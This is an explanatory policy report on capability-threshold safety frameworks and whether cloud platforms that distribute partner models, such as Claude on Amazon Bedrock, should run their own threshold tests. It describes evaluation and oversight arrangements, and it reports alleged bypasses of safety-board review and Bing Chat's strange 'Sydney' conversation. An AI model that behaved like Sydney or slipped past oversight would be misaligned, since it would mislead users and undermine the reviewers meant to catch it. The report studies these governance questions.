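# Capability-threshold safety frameworks and platforms that distribute AI models they did not train

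## How threshold frameworks work and what a model distributor does

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which an AI company promises extra safeguards or a halt. The usual example is a model good enough to help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, publish policies that tie tests, safeguards and release decisions to such thresholds. These policies have different names, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework. This report calls them all threshold frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By December 2025 there were twelve, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that specialises in testing AI models.

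Three of the twelve come from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the largest cloud companies, or hyperscalers. These companies train their own models and also run platforms where customers can use models from other firms. On Amazon Bedrock, for instance, a business can use Anthropic's Claude as easily as Amazon's own Nova. Here Anthropic is the developer, the company that trained the model. Amazon is the distributor, the company that makes the model available, and Claude is a partner model on Amazon's platform. What a threshold should require of the distributor is disputed.

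### The four steps of a framework

Under a threshold framework, a company sets a threshold, tests its model against it, adds safeguards if the model reaches it, and then decides whether to release the model. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body to which all three hyperscalers belong, describes this as an "if-then" structure. According to the report, the structure is useful for dangers that have not yet appeared because the company decides in advance what will trigger a response. Amazon's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons illustrates these steps.

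Amazon sets this threshold at a model that can give expert-level, interactive instruction that would let someone without subject expertise reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. The instruction must also give "material uplift". Uplift is the ability a model adds to what a person could already do with other tools, such as a search engine. Researchers measure it with a controlled trial in which one group has the model and the other does not. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes most published biological thresholds as slight variations on one question, whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise.

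Whether an ability counts as uplift depends heavily on what the comparison group is allowed to use. Amazon compares its model with other publicly available research and tools and gives no date, so an ability that counts as uplift one year may not count the next if those tools improve. OpenAI measures against the tools available in 2021. The Frontier Model Forum says a fixed baseline could hold back a careful company while less careful rivals go ahead, but a moving one could let risk grow by small steps.

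The second step is to test whether the model has reached a threshold. A model can look harmless because the testers did not try hard enough. Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's full ability through better prompting, access to tools or further training, and METR found that seven of the twelve frameworks commit to it. Amazon calls this kind of test a "maximal capability evaluation". The company promises to combine automated benchmarks, attacks by expert testers and uplift studies, reasoning that one evaluation is rarely conclusive.

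*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) shows how this works in practice. The Amazon team ran the model at three levels of reasoning effort and reported the best result. The model scored about 82% on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and 71% on the chemistry set. On a benchmark where each question contains one error in a laboratory procedure, it found the right fix 49% of the time, compared with 34% for the older Nova 1.0 Pro. It scored 29% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard troubleshooting problems on which expert virologists with internet access average 22.1%.

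The model beat virologists on their own test, but Amazon's threshold concerns what a non-expert can reliably do with the model's help, which no quiz measures. So Amazon also hired an outside firm, Nemesys Insights, to run an uplift study with nearly 800 participants. Nemesys put the model below the overall CBRN threshold but found a meaningful gain in the radiological part, where people using the model produced better scientific and technical components of an attack plan. Amazon responded with stronger filters and closer monitoring on those topics, which it was not required to do under its framework for a model below the threshold. Amazon attaches no number to "material" or "reliably", so it was a matter of judgment that a meaningful gain in planning fell short of them.

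Safeguards are the third step. Amazon divides them into safety measures, which keep users from drawing out a released model's dangerous ability, and security measures, which protect the model's weights (the trained parameters needed to run it) from theft. The safety measures include removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to behave as intended, filtering inputs and outputs, making the model hard to corrupt through further training, and responding to incidents. Only the developer can apply the first two, because they happen during training. Amazon then tests the model again with the safeguards in place.

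The last step is deciding whether to deploy the model. At Amazon, the testing team must report any result over the threshold to the senior vice president in charge of the model, the chief security officer and the lawyers. Senior leadership approves the plan for safeguards, reviews the second round of tests and makes a "go/no-go" decision. Amazon promises that if the safeguards do not hold, it will not deploy the model until it has better ones. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks.

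### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their first frameworks unprompted. Most of the others followed a promise that companies made to governments in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul, hosted by the British and South Korean governments. The official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is dated 21 May. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a policy archive's copy of the text, lists sixteen signatories: the three hyperscalers, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral AI, Cohere, Inflection AI, Zhipu.ai, IBM, Samsung Electronics, Naver, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. On 7 February 2025, days before the follow-up summit in Paris, the British government added Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai, according to MLex (2025).

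The commitments are voluntary. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the Paris summit. By METR's count, eight of the twenty still had none in December 2025.

The required contents of a framework follow the same four steps in more general terms. Signatories promise to assess the risks of their models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, and to explain with examples how they chose them. They must say how they will find and apply mitigations and what they will do if a model exceeds a threshold. They promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation would bring its risk back under the threshold. They also promise to assign responsibility and resources for carrying out the framework, report publicly on its progress, and explain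 what part outsiders such as governments and academics play.

The signatories undertake to "develop and deploy their frontier AI models and systems responsibly", and both verbs recur through the document. Responsible deployment is therefore a duty separate from responsible development, and supporters of testing by distributors build on that. But the commitment applies to "their" models, and the signatories leave "their" undefined, although they define "frontier AI" (highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones) and "home governments". A model that Anthropic trained and Amazon runs for paying customers could be Anthropic's alone, or Amazon's as well. Amazon chose the narrower reading for its own framework, which refers to frontier models "developed by Amazon".

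The commitments also include a note that thresholds can be based on model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or "deployment contexts". Risk assessments should take into account the context in which a company develops and deploys the model. A signatory could therefore write a threshold that depends on who can access a model and through what kind of service, and still comply with the wording of the commitments.

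### How a model reaches customers

"Distribution" covers several arrangements that give the distributor very different amounts of control. In some, the distributor has the weights on its own machines and can inspect traffic. In others, it only handles billing. The table lists the five main forms. "Inferred" marks entries based on who runs the machines, not on a written rule.

| Form | Example | Who holds the weights | Who sees the prompts | Who can switch access off |
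|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service run by the distributor | Claude on Amazon Bedrock | The distributor, in accounts closed to the developer | Normally no staff at either company; for a few models the distributor stores traffic and may read it | The distributor; the developer sets conditions of access |
| Resale, with the developer running the model | Claude in Microsoft Foundry | The developer, on its own servers or the distributor's | The developer | Both (inferred) |
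| Deployment into the customer's cloud account | Open models on Foundry managed compute | A copy sits on capacity that the customer rents | The customer; the platform may run automated checks | The customer, and the platform by closing the account (inferred) |
| Download hub | Hugging Face | The hub and everyone who has downloaded a copy (inferred) | Whoever runs the copy (inferred) | The hub can remove the file; nobody can recall the copies (inferred) |
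| Bare computing power | Rented servers | The customer (inferred) | The customer (inferred) | The cloud company, by closing the account (inferred) |

Bedrock is the clearest case of a managed service. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, receives a model from its developer and copies it into accounts that only the Bedrock team operates. According to AWS's *Data protection*, developers have no access to those accounts, so they cannot see the logs or the customers' prompts. AWS staff do not normally see them either, but there are exceptions for particular models. For most OpenAI models, if AWS's classifiers flag traffic, AWS keeps it for up to 30 days and checks it by machine, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days. Its staff may read that traffic, according to AWS's *Data retention*,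 because Anthropic requires customers to accept human review in order to use the models.

That arrangement is recent. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that when Fable 5 came to Bedrock in June 2026, customers had to agree to let Anthropic keep their prompts for 30 days, with human review. AWS now describes that setting as legacy and says it shares no content with developers. Review of the same model on the same platform moved from the developer to the distributor within a few months, so the entries in the table are commercial settings that the two companies can renegotiate.

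Control over customers is similarly divided. AWS may suspend a customer who will not answer questions about a suspected violation, including a violation of the developer's usage policy. Microsoft sells models from xAI, Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs under its own customer agreement, but its terms let xAI, Meta and Black Forest Labs enforce their conditions directly against the customer. Governments can also restrict access. Virtualization Review (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic said a US export-control directive had suspended access to Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States.

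Resale looks much the same to the customer, who signs in through the cloud company and pays on its bill, but the developer operates the service. *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic's guide to using Claude through Microsoft's model platform, describes two versions, one on Microsoft's Azure hardware and one on Anthropic's own infrastructure. Anthropic operates both and reviews the content that its safety systems flag. The Fable and Mythos models come only in the version on Anthropic's infrastructure, so Microsoft sells access to them without having the weights on its machines. The guide doesn't specify who may suspend a customer, but either company could, since Anthropic runs the model and Microsoft controls the subscription.

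A distributor can sell the same model both as a service it operates and as one the developer operates. AWS sells Claude on Bedrock, where AWS operates everything, and Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic does. AWS tells customers of the second product that Anthropic processes their data outside the AWS boundary. Whether Amazon can monitor the use of Claude therefore depends on which product the customer bought.

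A distributor sees less of how a model is used when customers deploy it in their own accounts. Microsoft offers both open and protected partner models on "managed compute", which Microsoft (2026) describes as dedicated computing capacity for open-source and custom models, rented by the hour. According to Microsoft's overview of the catalogue, the model provider chooses between managed compute and the "serverless" options, in which the customer manages no machines. Some monitoring is still possible when customers deploy models themselves. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* explains that AWS runs automated abuse checks, without human review, on versions of its Nova models that customers deploy through its SageMaker service. Although Nova models are Amazon's own, the technique does not depend on who trained the model.

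A download hub has less control over the models it distributes. Hugging Face stores models for others to download, which suits open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can obtain and run. Once a user has a copy, the hub has no technical control over it. The same open-weight model can also be available through a hyperscaler. Hugging Face offers models from its hub on Foundry's managed compute, where users have access to content filters and adversarial testing tools that a private download lacks. Renting out bare computing power is at the edge of what counts as distribution, and arguably outside it, since the cloud company may not know that a customer is running a model. AWS's general rule is that it protects the cloud infrastructure and the customer is responsible for the content on it.

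The hyperscalers both train models and distribute models that other companies trained. In a transparency report to the OECD, Amazon described itself as "both a developer and deployer of AI", though the report then concentrates on its own Nova models. Google trains Gemini and also sells Claude through its Vertex AI platform (InfoQ, 2026). Microsoft trains smaller models and sells many larger ones from other companies, but its 2026 description of Foundry blurs the difference by listing the models that Azure sells directly, including OpenAI's, as "first-party". The balance between the two roles also shifts. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) relayed a report that Amazon was cutting back several Nova models to concentrate on a new frontier effort, while it continued to sell its partners' models through Bedrock.

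Hugging Face trains some models but mainly distributes models that others trained. It is not among the twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments, and none of the twelve frameworks on METR's list is from Hugging Face.

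## The view that thresholds belong to the company that trains the model

On the narrowest view, a capability threshold binds only the company that trained the model. Anthropic tests Claude against its own thresholds and adds any safeguards the results require. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can then sell access to Claude, relying on those results instead of running their own tests. All three distributors' frameworks leave room for this, because none clearly requires the company to test a partner model that it sells unchanged.

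### Whose models the frameworks cover

Amazon's framework is the most explicit about covering only models the company developed. The phrase "developed by Amazon" appears both in its central promise and in the rule that models must be tested before deployment. The reporting line also fits only in-house models, because it runs to the senior vice president for the team that developed the model, and Amazon has no such team for another company's model. Amazon promises to revisit the framework at least once a year, but its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), dated November of that year, still links to the same text.

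Google's definitions also tie its thresholds to the models it trains. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is version 3.1, dated 17 April, and at the end of July it was still the newest version listed on the company's web page, Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*. Its glossary describes frontier models partly as those whose general abilities "near or exceed those of other Google models". The word "other" makes sense only if the frontier model is itself Google's. Google also runs its risk process on checkpoints, the snapshots that a developer saves during training. The process looks for risks that could stem from "our models", which leaves out Anthropic's Claude, even though Google's definition of an external deployment as a release to anyone outside the company would, read literally, seem to cover selling Claude on Vertex AI.

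Nvidia signed up to the Seoul commitments later than the hyperscalers. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* that the company had no frontier models under development but could still apply its existing risk framework to "our advanced AI models". The framework can therefore cover models that are not at the frontier, but only if they are Nvidia's own.

Microsoft's position is harder to interpret because its wording has changed. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) begins with a screening step, the "leading indicator assessment", in which the company benchmarks general abilities such as scientific reasoning and software engineering. Only models that do very well go on to deeper tests for dangerous abilities. The 2025 version applied this screening to any model that Microsoft's teams were optimising for frontier capabilities, or that the company "otherwise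 expects may have frontier capabilities". It also applied to any model whose pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, took more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOPs), the arithmetic steps used to measure computing effort, or compute.

Neither trigger depended on who had trained the model, so a sufficiently large OpenAI model on Azure could have met both. The passage opened by referring to "Microsoft's most advanced models", but that possessive is as vague as the "their" in the Seoul commitments. Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), submitted to the OECD in April 2025, described the framework as concerning the "development and deployment of highly capable AI models".

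Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2026 replaced both triggers. The company now screens any model "in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws", naming the EU AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. This probably excludes partner models, although the quoted wording alone could cover them, since a law can regulate Claude whoever sells it. Microsoft runs the screening during pre-training, which it can't do for a model that another company trained. It also has a separate rule for third-party models that it fine-tunes, and that rule would have little purpose if every powerful partner model were already in scope.

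The clearest statement is in an appendix, where Microsoft twice says that the framework "governs first party frontier model development at Microsoft". The phrase appears in the entries for loss of control and harmful manipulation, two dangers that the company added in 2026. The important word is "development", because "first party" alone could include OpenAI's models, which Microsoft has also labelled that way when it sells them directly through Azure.

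According to the change log, the revision was meant to align the framework's scope with that of regulations. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) adds that the changes "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". If so, the 2026 text describes an existing practice, and Microsoft probably never read the broad 2025 triggers as requiring it to screen its partners' models.

### The one-third rule

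Under the 2026 version, a partner model clearly comes into scope if Microsoft fine-tunes it enough. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a narrower set of data. Microsoft screens any model, its own or another company's, that it fine-tunes with more than a third of the compute used to train the base model. This is consistent with the idea that thresholds follow training, since a company that uses that much compute has done a substantial part of the training itself.

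The rule requires Microsoft to know how much compute went into the base model, which developers often keep private. When Microsoft does not know the figure, it assumes 10²⁵ FLOPs and takes a third of that. The trigger therefore varies widely.

| Compute of the base model (FLOPs) | Fine-tuning that triggers the screening (FLOPs) | Relative to the default |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Default |
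| 10²⁵ | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Same |
| 10²⁶ | About 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10 times higher |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | About 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 50 times higher |

For any base model above 10²⁵ FLOPs, the rule is stricter when Microsoft does not know the base model's training compute. Suppose Microsoft fine-tunes a partner's model with 10²⁵ FLOPs and has no figure for the base. That is three times the default trigger, so Microsoft must run the screening. If the partner then discloses that the base model took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, the fine-tuning is 2% of that and screening is no longer required, although the model has not changed. A cautious default is reasonable when the figure is missing. The odd result comes from using a fixed fraction for very large models. Once a base model passes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, the fine-tuning needed to trigger the rule exceeds 10²⁶, which was enough in 2025 to bring a new model into the framework.

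The one-third fraction Microsoft uses also appears in the European Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models (2025), where it determines when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's legal duties for the modified version. The guidelines also use the same default as Microsoft for the most capable class of models when the original compute is unknown. The rule was designed to settle when a modifier legally becomes a developer, not when fine-tuning makes a model dangerous, and compute is a rough guide to that danger. In 2025 Microsoft called the link between pre-training compute and performance imperfect. Amazon trains its models to withstand malicious fine-tuning by customers who want to undo the safety training. Those customers could rarely afford a third of a frontier model's training compute, so Amazon evidently thinks that much smaller changes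 can matter.

The rule applies only to fine-tuning that Microsoft does. It does not apply when a customer fine-tunes a partner model on Microsoft's platform. It also does not apply when Microsoft gives a partner model new tools or builds it into an agent, because neither step uses training compute. Yet when Microsoft tests thoroughly for dangerous capabilities, it connects the model to tools and combines several copies of it, on the grounds that these techniques bring out more of what the model can do.

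Offering a model unchanged uses no fine-tuning compute, so it never triggers the one-third rule, however capable the model is. For example, Microsoft's autonomy threshold classes a model as high risk if it can complete several days' worth of general work without human help. Microsoft would have to reduce that risk to medium or low before deploying a model it had trained, but it has no obligations under the framework when it sells a partner's model unchanged. Whether anyone must act then depends on the partner's own thresholds.

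### Whom the laws regulate

Because Microsoft ties its screening to legislation, the scope of its framework depends partly on how legislators define the companies they regulate. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) applies to a "frontier developer", a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The model must have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the person must have used, or intend to use, that much compute to train it. A cloud company that only sells the model does not meet this definition. Only "large" frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework.

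New York's legislature also based its definition on training. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025 defined a "large developer" as a person that "has trained at least one frontier model" and had spent more than $100 million on compute for such models. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

The EU's definition is broader. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how "providers" of such models can meet their duties under the AI Act. The act defines a provider as someone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. A company could therefore be the provider of a model that it paid another firm to train. Selling Claude under Anthropic's name would not seem to make Amazon its provider, but a hyperscaler that put its own name on a commissioned model would find it harder to argue that thresholds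 were another company's responsibility. Microsoft accepts the provider's role for models it trains, and says it published a model card and a summary of the training data for its image generator MAI-Image-1 under the code.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, also leaves out two of the three hyperscalers, Microsoft and Amazon, although both sell models from several of the signatories. NDTV Profit (2026) named the companies that signed it with President Trump as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The absence of Microsoft and Amazon is weak evidence that the accord was meant only for companies that train frontier models, because Nvidia signed it and had said a year earlier that it was not developing any.

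### The case for leaving the tests to the developer

The hyperscalers mostly state the limits of their frameworks without defending them. The best defence of those limits is that much of what the frameworks require is work only the developer can do.

Microsoft screens a model at four points: during pre-training, after pre-training, after the later stages of training, and before deployment. A distributor normally sees a partner's model only at the last of these, so it can't compare checkpoints and notice that an ability is growing quickly, as the developer can. Serious elicitation includes fine-tuning the model towards the dangerous task, which requires the weights or something close to them. The developer can also do more about a bad result, since only it can change the training or stop it. Microsoft promises to pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently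 mitigate, but it can't pause the development of another company's model.

Some of the dangers also arise before a model is distributed. Google DeepMind requires safeguards for certain uses of a model by its own staff, such as building internal security infrastructure or automating AI research. The company may use records of how much its own work is speeding up to judge whether a model has reached its thresholds for AI research. A distributor has no such records, and the developer's staff may have been using the model for months by the time the distributor receives it.

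This argument from access is strong for training and internal use but weaker for the security of the weights. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS holds the weights of partner models, so a thief could take Claude's from Amazon as well as from Anthropic. The distributor of a managed service therefore has part of the job of protecting the weights, whether or not its framework mentions partner models. Microsoft says it can protect a model at every layer because it operates the infrastructure on which "its models" are trained and deployed. That reasoning also applies to the partner models Microsoft hosts, because it operates the infrastructure they run on.

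Another argument concerns accountability. Under Microsoft's framework, the senior executives who approve a deployment must also judge whether the staff made a "good faith attempt to determine the ultimate capabilities of the model". Executives can reasonably vouch for tests that their own staff designed and ran, but it is much harder for them to vouch for a partner's tests, or for a partial repeat of them. If both companies had to approve the model, each might rely on the other's approval and look less closely. When the decision stays with the developer, regulators and the public know whom to ask if a threshold test turns out to be wrong.

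A company that is accountable for a threshold also chooses it, and companies choose differently. Amazon sets its threshold for automated AI research at a model that can replace human researchers and fully automate the work of producing frontier models that pose severe risks. Microsoft reserves its highest risk level, "critical", for a similar capability, but also requires extra safeguards one level below, for a model that can do several days of general work. If thresholds belong to developers, its developer's threshold applies to each model on every platform. A customer choosing between two models on the same platform may therefore be choosing between two safety standards without knowing it. The view depends on every developer's threshold being strict enough to make that tolerable.

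Repeating the tests would also require many more participants. If Anthropic and all three hyperscalers each ran an uplift study on a single Claude model, as large as the 800-person study of Nova 2.0 Lite, they would need about 3,200 participants, and the same number again for the next model. Specialists would be hard to find too. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft worked with eight firms and government institutes that have deep expertise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Amazon had already used Nemesys Insights, which ran the Nova 2.0 Lite study, for the CBRN evaluation of an earlier model, Nova Premier, and METR for the evaluation of automated AI research. If many distributors commissioned full evaluations of the same models, they would compete for a small pool of experts who could otherwise be testing new ones.

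This argument is persuasive against repeating every threshold test in full, but much less so against running a cheap one. A set of automated benchmark questions costs little to run, and Microsoft uses its screening step to save its expensive tests for the few models that need them. A distributor could screen its partners' models in the same way.

Finally, the tests themselves can be dangerous. A good test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon consists of hard, realistic questions with correct answers. Microsoft says it takes care to limit what it calls information hazards when it publishes information about its models' abilities. Testers also need to see what the model can do without its safeguards. Microsoft tested MAI-Image-1 first as a raw model and then with its filters on. The equivalent for a language model with dangerous knowledge of biology would be a version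 that answers everything, and someone could steal it from any distributor that received it.

This is a good reason to keep such material away from small platforms. It is a weaker reason to exempt Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which already write or commission CBRN tests for their own models and have secure places to run them. They might not need their own copy of a model without safeguards, because the developer could give them temporary access to one on its servers. The argument applies much better to a download hub such as Hugging Face than to a hyperscaler, though developers have often already made the weights of the hub's models public.

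### What happens to partner models outside the frameworks

A company can leave partner models out of its threshold framework and still review them elsewhere. Microsoft says more about this than Amazon or Google. It describes its framework as part of a broader AI governance programme that applies to "all AI models and systems developed and deployed by Microsoft". This might mean every model the company either develops or deploys, including Claude and OpenAI's models, or only those it both develops and deploys. A later passage of the same document states the rule more narrowly, for all models "developed by Microsoft".

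The programme's main instrument is an internal rulebook called the Responsible AI Standard. Over the past year Microsoft reorganised it into a Developer Chapter and a Deployer Chapter, giving itself separate rules as a deployer for the first time. The Deployer Chapter covers third-party applications, meaning finished products that Microsoft uses itself or provides to others. A partner model that customers rent through Microsoft's Foundry platform is not an application, so it more likely comes under the Developer Chapter's rules for platform services, since Microsoft develops the platform. Those rules first require a product team to "know" its technology, which means working out which capabilities or uses need further assessment.

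Further requirements apply in particular situations, including for frontier models. Microsoft says that teams following these requirements arrive at the same expectations as in the Frontier Governance Framework. If so, the requirements are probably also limited to models that Microsoft develops or substantially fine-tunes.

Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft's programme reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, and more than 450 "sensitive uses" of AI. Some of these products contain partner models, because Microsoft's applications can combine its own models with those of other companies. A sensitive use is one that might affect someone's legal status or opportunities, cause serious injury, or restrict human rights, such as a system that decides who gets priority for healthcare. But the reviewers consider what a customer will do with the product, whereas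 a threshold test measures what the worst customer could do with the model. The only individual models Microsoft gives as examples are its own, the MAI series and a small model called Fara-7B.

The difference matters because the company divides risks between its two sets of rules. Microsoft describes its framework as covering risks that come from a model's capabilities, such as help with weapons, while its broader programme manages a wider set, including risks that depend on culture, local law and the particular use. Amazon and Google DeepMind make much the same division, handling severe risks under their frameworks and others under the rest of their responsible AI practices. When a partner's model falls outside the framework, the company may still review it thoroughly for bias, privacy or harmful content. But the framework was written to assess whether a model could help a novice make a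 weapon, and on the developer-only view that assessment is entirely the partner's responsibility.

Microsoft could answer it. Its central testing platform now includes public benchmarks for hazardous content and for biology research, which would work on a partner's model as well as on its own. Because the framework does not promise such tests, customers, regulators and partners cannot count on them, though Microsoft may run them anyway.

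### Developers without a framework

The developer-only view assumes that the developer has a threshold, but many do not. Microsoft sells models from xAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, and only xAI and Meta are on METR's list of companies with frameworks. A threshold for biological weapons means little for Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators. It matters more for Mistral, which trains general-purpose language models and had promised at Seoul to publish a framework. If only the developer has a duty to test, and it has not accepted that duty, nobody has promised to test the model against any threshold.

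Defenders of the view can reasonably answer that most models from developers without a framework are less capable than the best ones and unlikely to reach a threshold. Microsoft similarly limits its framework to its most capable models to avoid "imposing requirements on less capable models" that its broader programme already governs. This answer holds only while these models stay well behind the frontier. Someone has to check that they do, and the developer-only view does not assign that task to anyone when the developer has no framework.

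Their other answer is that developers without a framework should be made to adopt one. Legislators can require this, though California's law applies only to companies above its revenue and compute thresholds. A distributor could also refuse to sell a model until its developer published a framework. The developer would still do the testing, as the view requires, but the distributor would have taken on its own responsibility for deciding which developers' promises were good enough.

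Google's framework raises another difficulty for this view. Google DeepMind writes that some safeguards lose much of their value unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own would protect society effectively only if "all relevant organizations" offered similar protection. If that is right, a well-run framework at one developer achieves little while customers can get the same abilities from a less careful developer, perhaps on the same cloud platform.

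The frameworks let companies take other developers' models into account. When Google DeepMind decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other publicly available models can do and how well their developers have protected them. It reasons that if others are similarly capable and poorly protected, releasing one more probably adds little risk. Microsoft counts only the uplift that a model provides beyond existing tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon likewise looks for uplift beyond what is publicly available. These comparisons are sensible for a company that only trains models, but when a company also distributes them, the comparison includes some models that it sells. Such a company could add a capable, weakly protected partner model to its platform without testing it, and later cite the availability of similar models as a reason to accept more risk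 from its own.

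## The view that distributors should run their own threshold tests

On this view, distributors should test models themselves because that is the simplest way to avoid selling untested ones. Amazon, for example, would measure Claude against Amazon's own thresholds before offering it on Bedrock. If Claude reached a threshold, Amazon would add safeguards, and it would refuse to sell the model if those did not work. Anthropic would still run its own tests.

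Supporters can argue that a hyperscaler makes a release decision whenever it offers a model to its customers, and that nobody should rely entirely on a developer's assessment of its own product. They can add that the companies promised at Seoul to assess risks before deploying models, and that hyperscalers already employ people who run these tests.

Few people publicly argue that distributors should run their own threshold tests. *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, an online forum post, came close by asking whether Microsoft's decisions would determine whether unsafe AI gets deployed, and added, "Why haven't I heard more about this?" The best support for the view is the precedent of Microsoft and OpenAI agreeing to review OpenAI's models together.

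### The Deployment Safety Board

Before the AI Safety Summit of 2023, the British government asked several AI companies to outline their safety policies in nine areas (*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, 2023). In its reply, Microsoft (2023) described a joint Deployment Safety Board with OpenAI. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one went to the board before its "first release or downstream deployment". Microsoft dated the board's processes to 2021, two years before Anthropic published the first threshold framework.

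Staff prepared written records for the board, drawing on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard and OpenAI's experience of building models. The records covered how the companies had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including through adversarial testing and, where appropriate, outside evaluations. The review also included "model capability discovery", or finding out what the model could do.

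OpenAI (2023), replying to the same request, wrote that the board "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". Both Microsoft and OpenAI therefore needed its approval to deploy an OpenAI model above that threshold. The board reviewed decisions about deployment but not training, so it became involved at the stage when a distributor normally does.

OpenAI called GPT-4 the "first eligible deployment", while Microsoft said the process had covered several frontier models. Both statements can be true if the other models came after GPT-4, but then the process had existed for a year or more before there was anything to review.

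Microsoft then ran a separate review of the model inside the finished product, where it could add safeguards and measure their effect. For Bing Chat, the search chatbot it built partly on GPT-4, Microsoft first tested the model with OpenAI. Its experts then attacked the application in several rounds before a limited preview, and other testers looked for problems that might arise in ordinary use. The safeguards included filters, standing instructions to the model and a cap on exchanges per session.

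This is only a partial precedent for testing by distributors. Microsoft helped to set and enforce thresholds for a partner's model, but the threshold review was joint. The review Microsoft ran alone covered how the product behaved with its safeguards. In their 2023 replies, neither company gave the thresholds or explained what would happen if the two disagreed.

### The disputed test in India

It is unclear whether Microsoft always waited for the board. In February 2023 a New York Times columnist published a conversation in which Bing Chat called itself Sydney and said it loved him. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered the chatbot months earlier. Microsoft told Semafor that it had started testing a chat feature based on "earlier models" in India in late 2020.

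In a June 2024 New York Times article, Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left OpenAI that April, alleged that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. He said others had told him that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. The board later learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, he said, and did nothing to stop a wider release.

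In the same article, Microsoft's spokesman Frank Shaw denied that the Indian tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after "a predecessor to the safety board" reviewed and approved it. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's 2023 statement that GPT-4 had gone through the joint board's process, unless the process is older than the board.

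Kokotajlo's account of the missing approval is second-hand, and Shaw was defending his employer, but both versions reflect badly on the review. If Kokotajlo is right, Microsoft gave users a frontier model without approval and faced no consequences. If Shaw is right, the reviewers approved a product that declared its love to a journalist within weeks. The second failure is less serious, because strange conversation is a different problem from help with weapons, and a model can pass a threshold review and still behave badly.

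The developer may have tried to avoid a review too. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company in May 2026. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that chief executive Sam Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip a safety board. Dupré calls it an internal board, so it may not have been the one shared with Microsoft. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and Altman. Musk's case was about OpenAI's move from non-profit to for-profit status, though, so the verdict is little evidence about this episode.

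### The end of the exclusive partnership

Microsoft's announcements of its later agreements with OpenAI do not make clear whether the board still exists. Microsoft (2025) said in October that it would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do whatever a person can. Its rights to models would run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Microsoft (2026) announced in April that the companies had made its licence non-exclusive and that OpenAI could now sell its products through any cloud provider.

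Microsoft did not mention the board in either announcement. Both were short summaries of commercial terms, so the omission is weak evidence that the board no longer exists. But if the board has ended, nothing in Microsoft's current framework clearly replaces it for OpenAI models that Microsoft sells unchanged.

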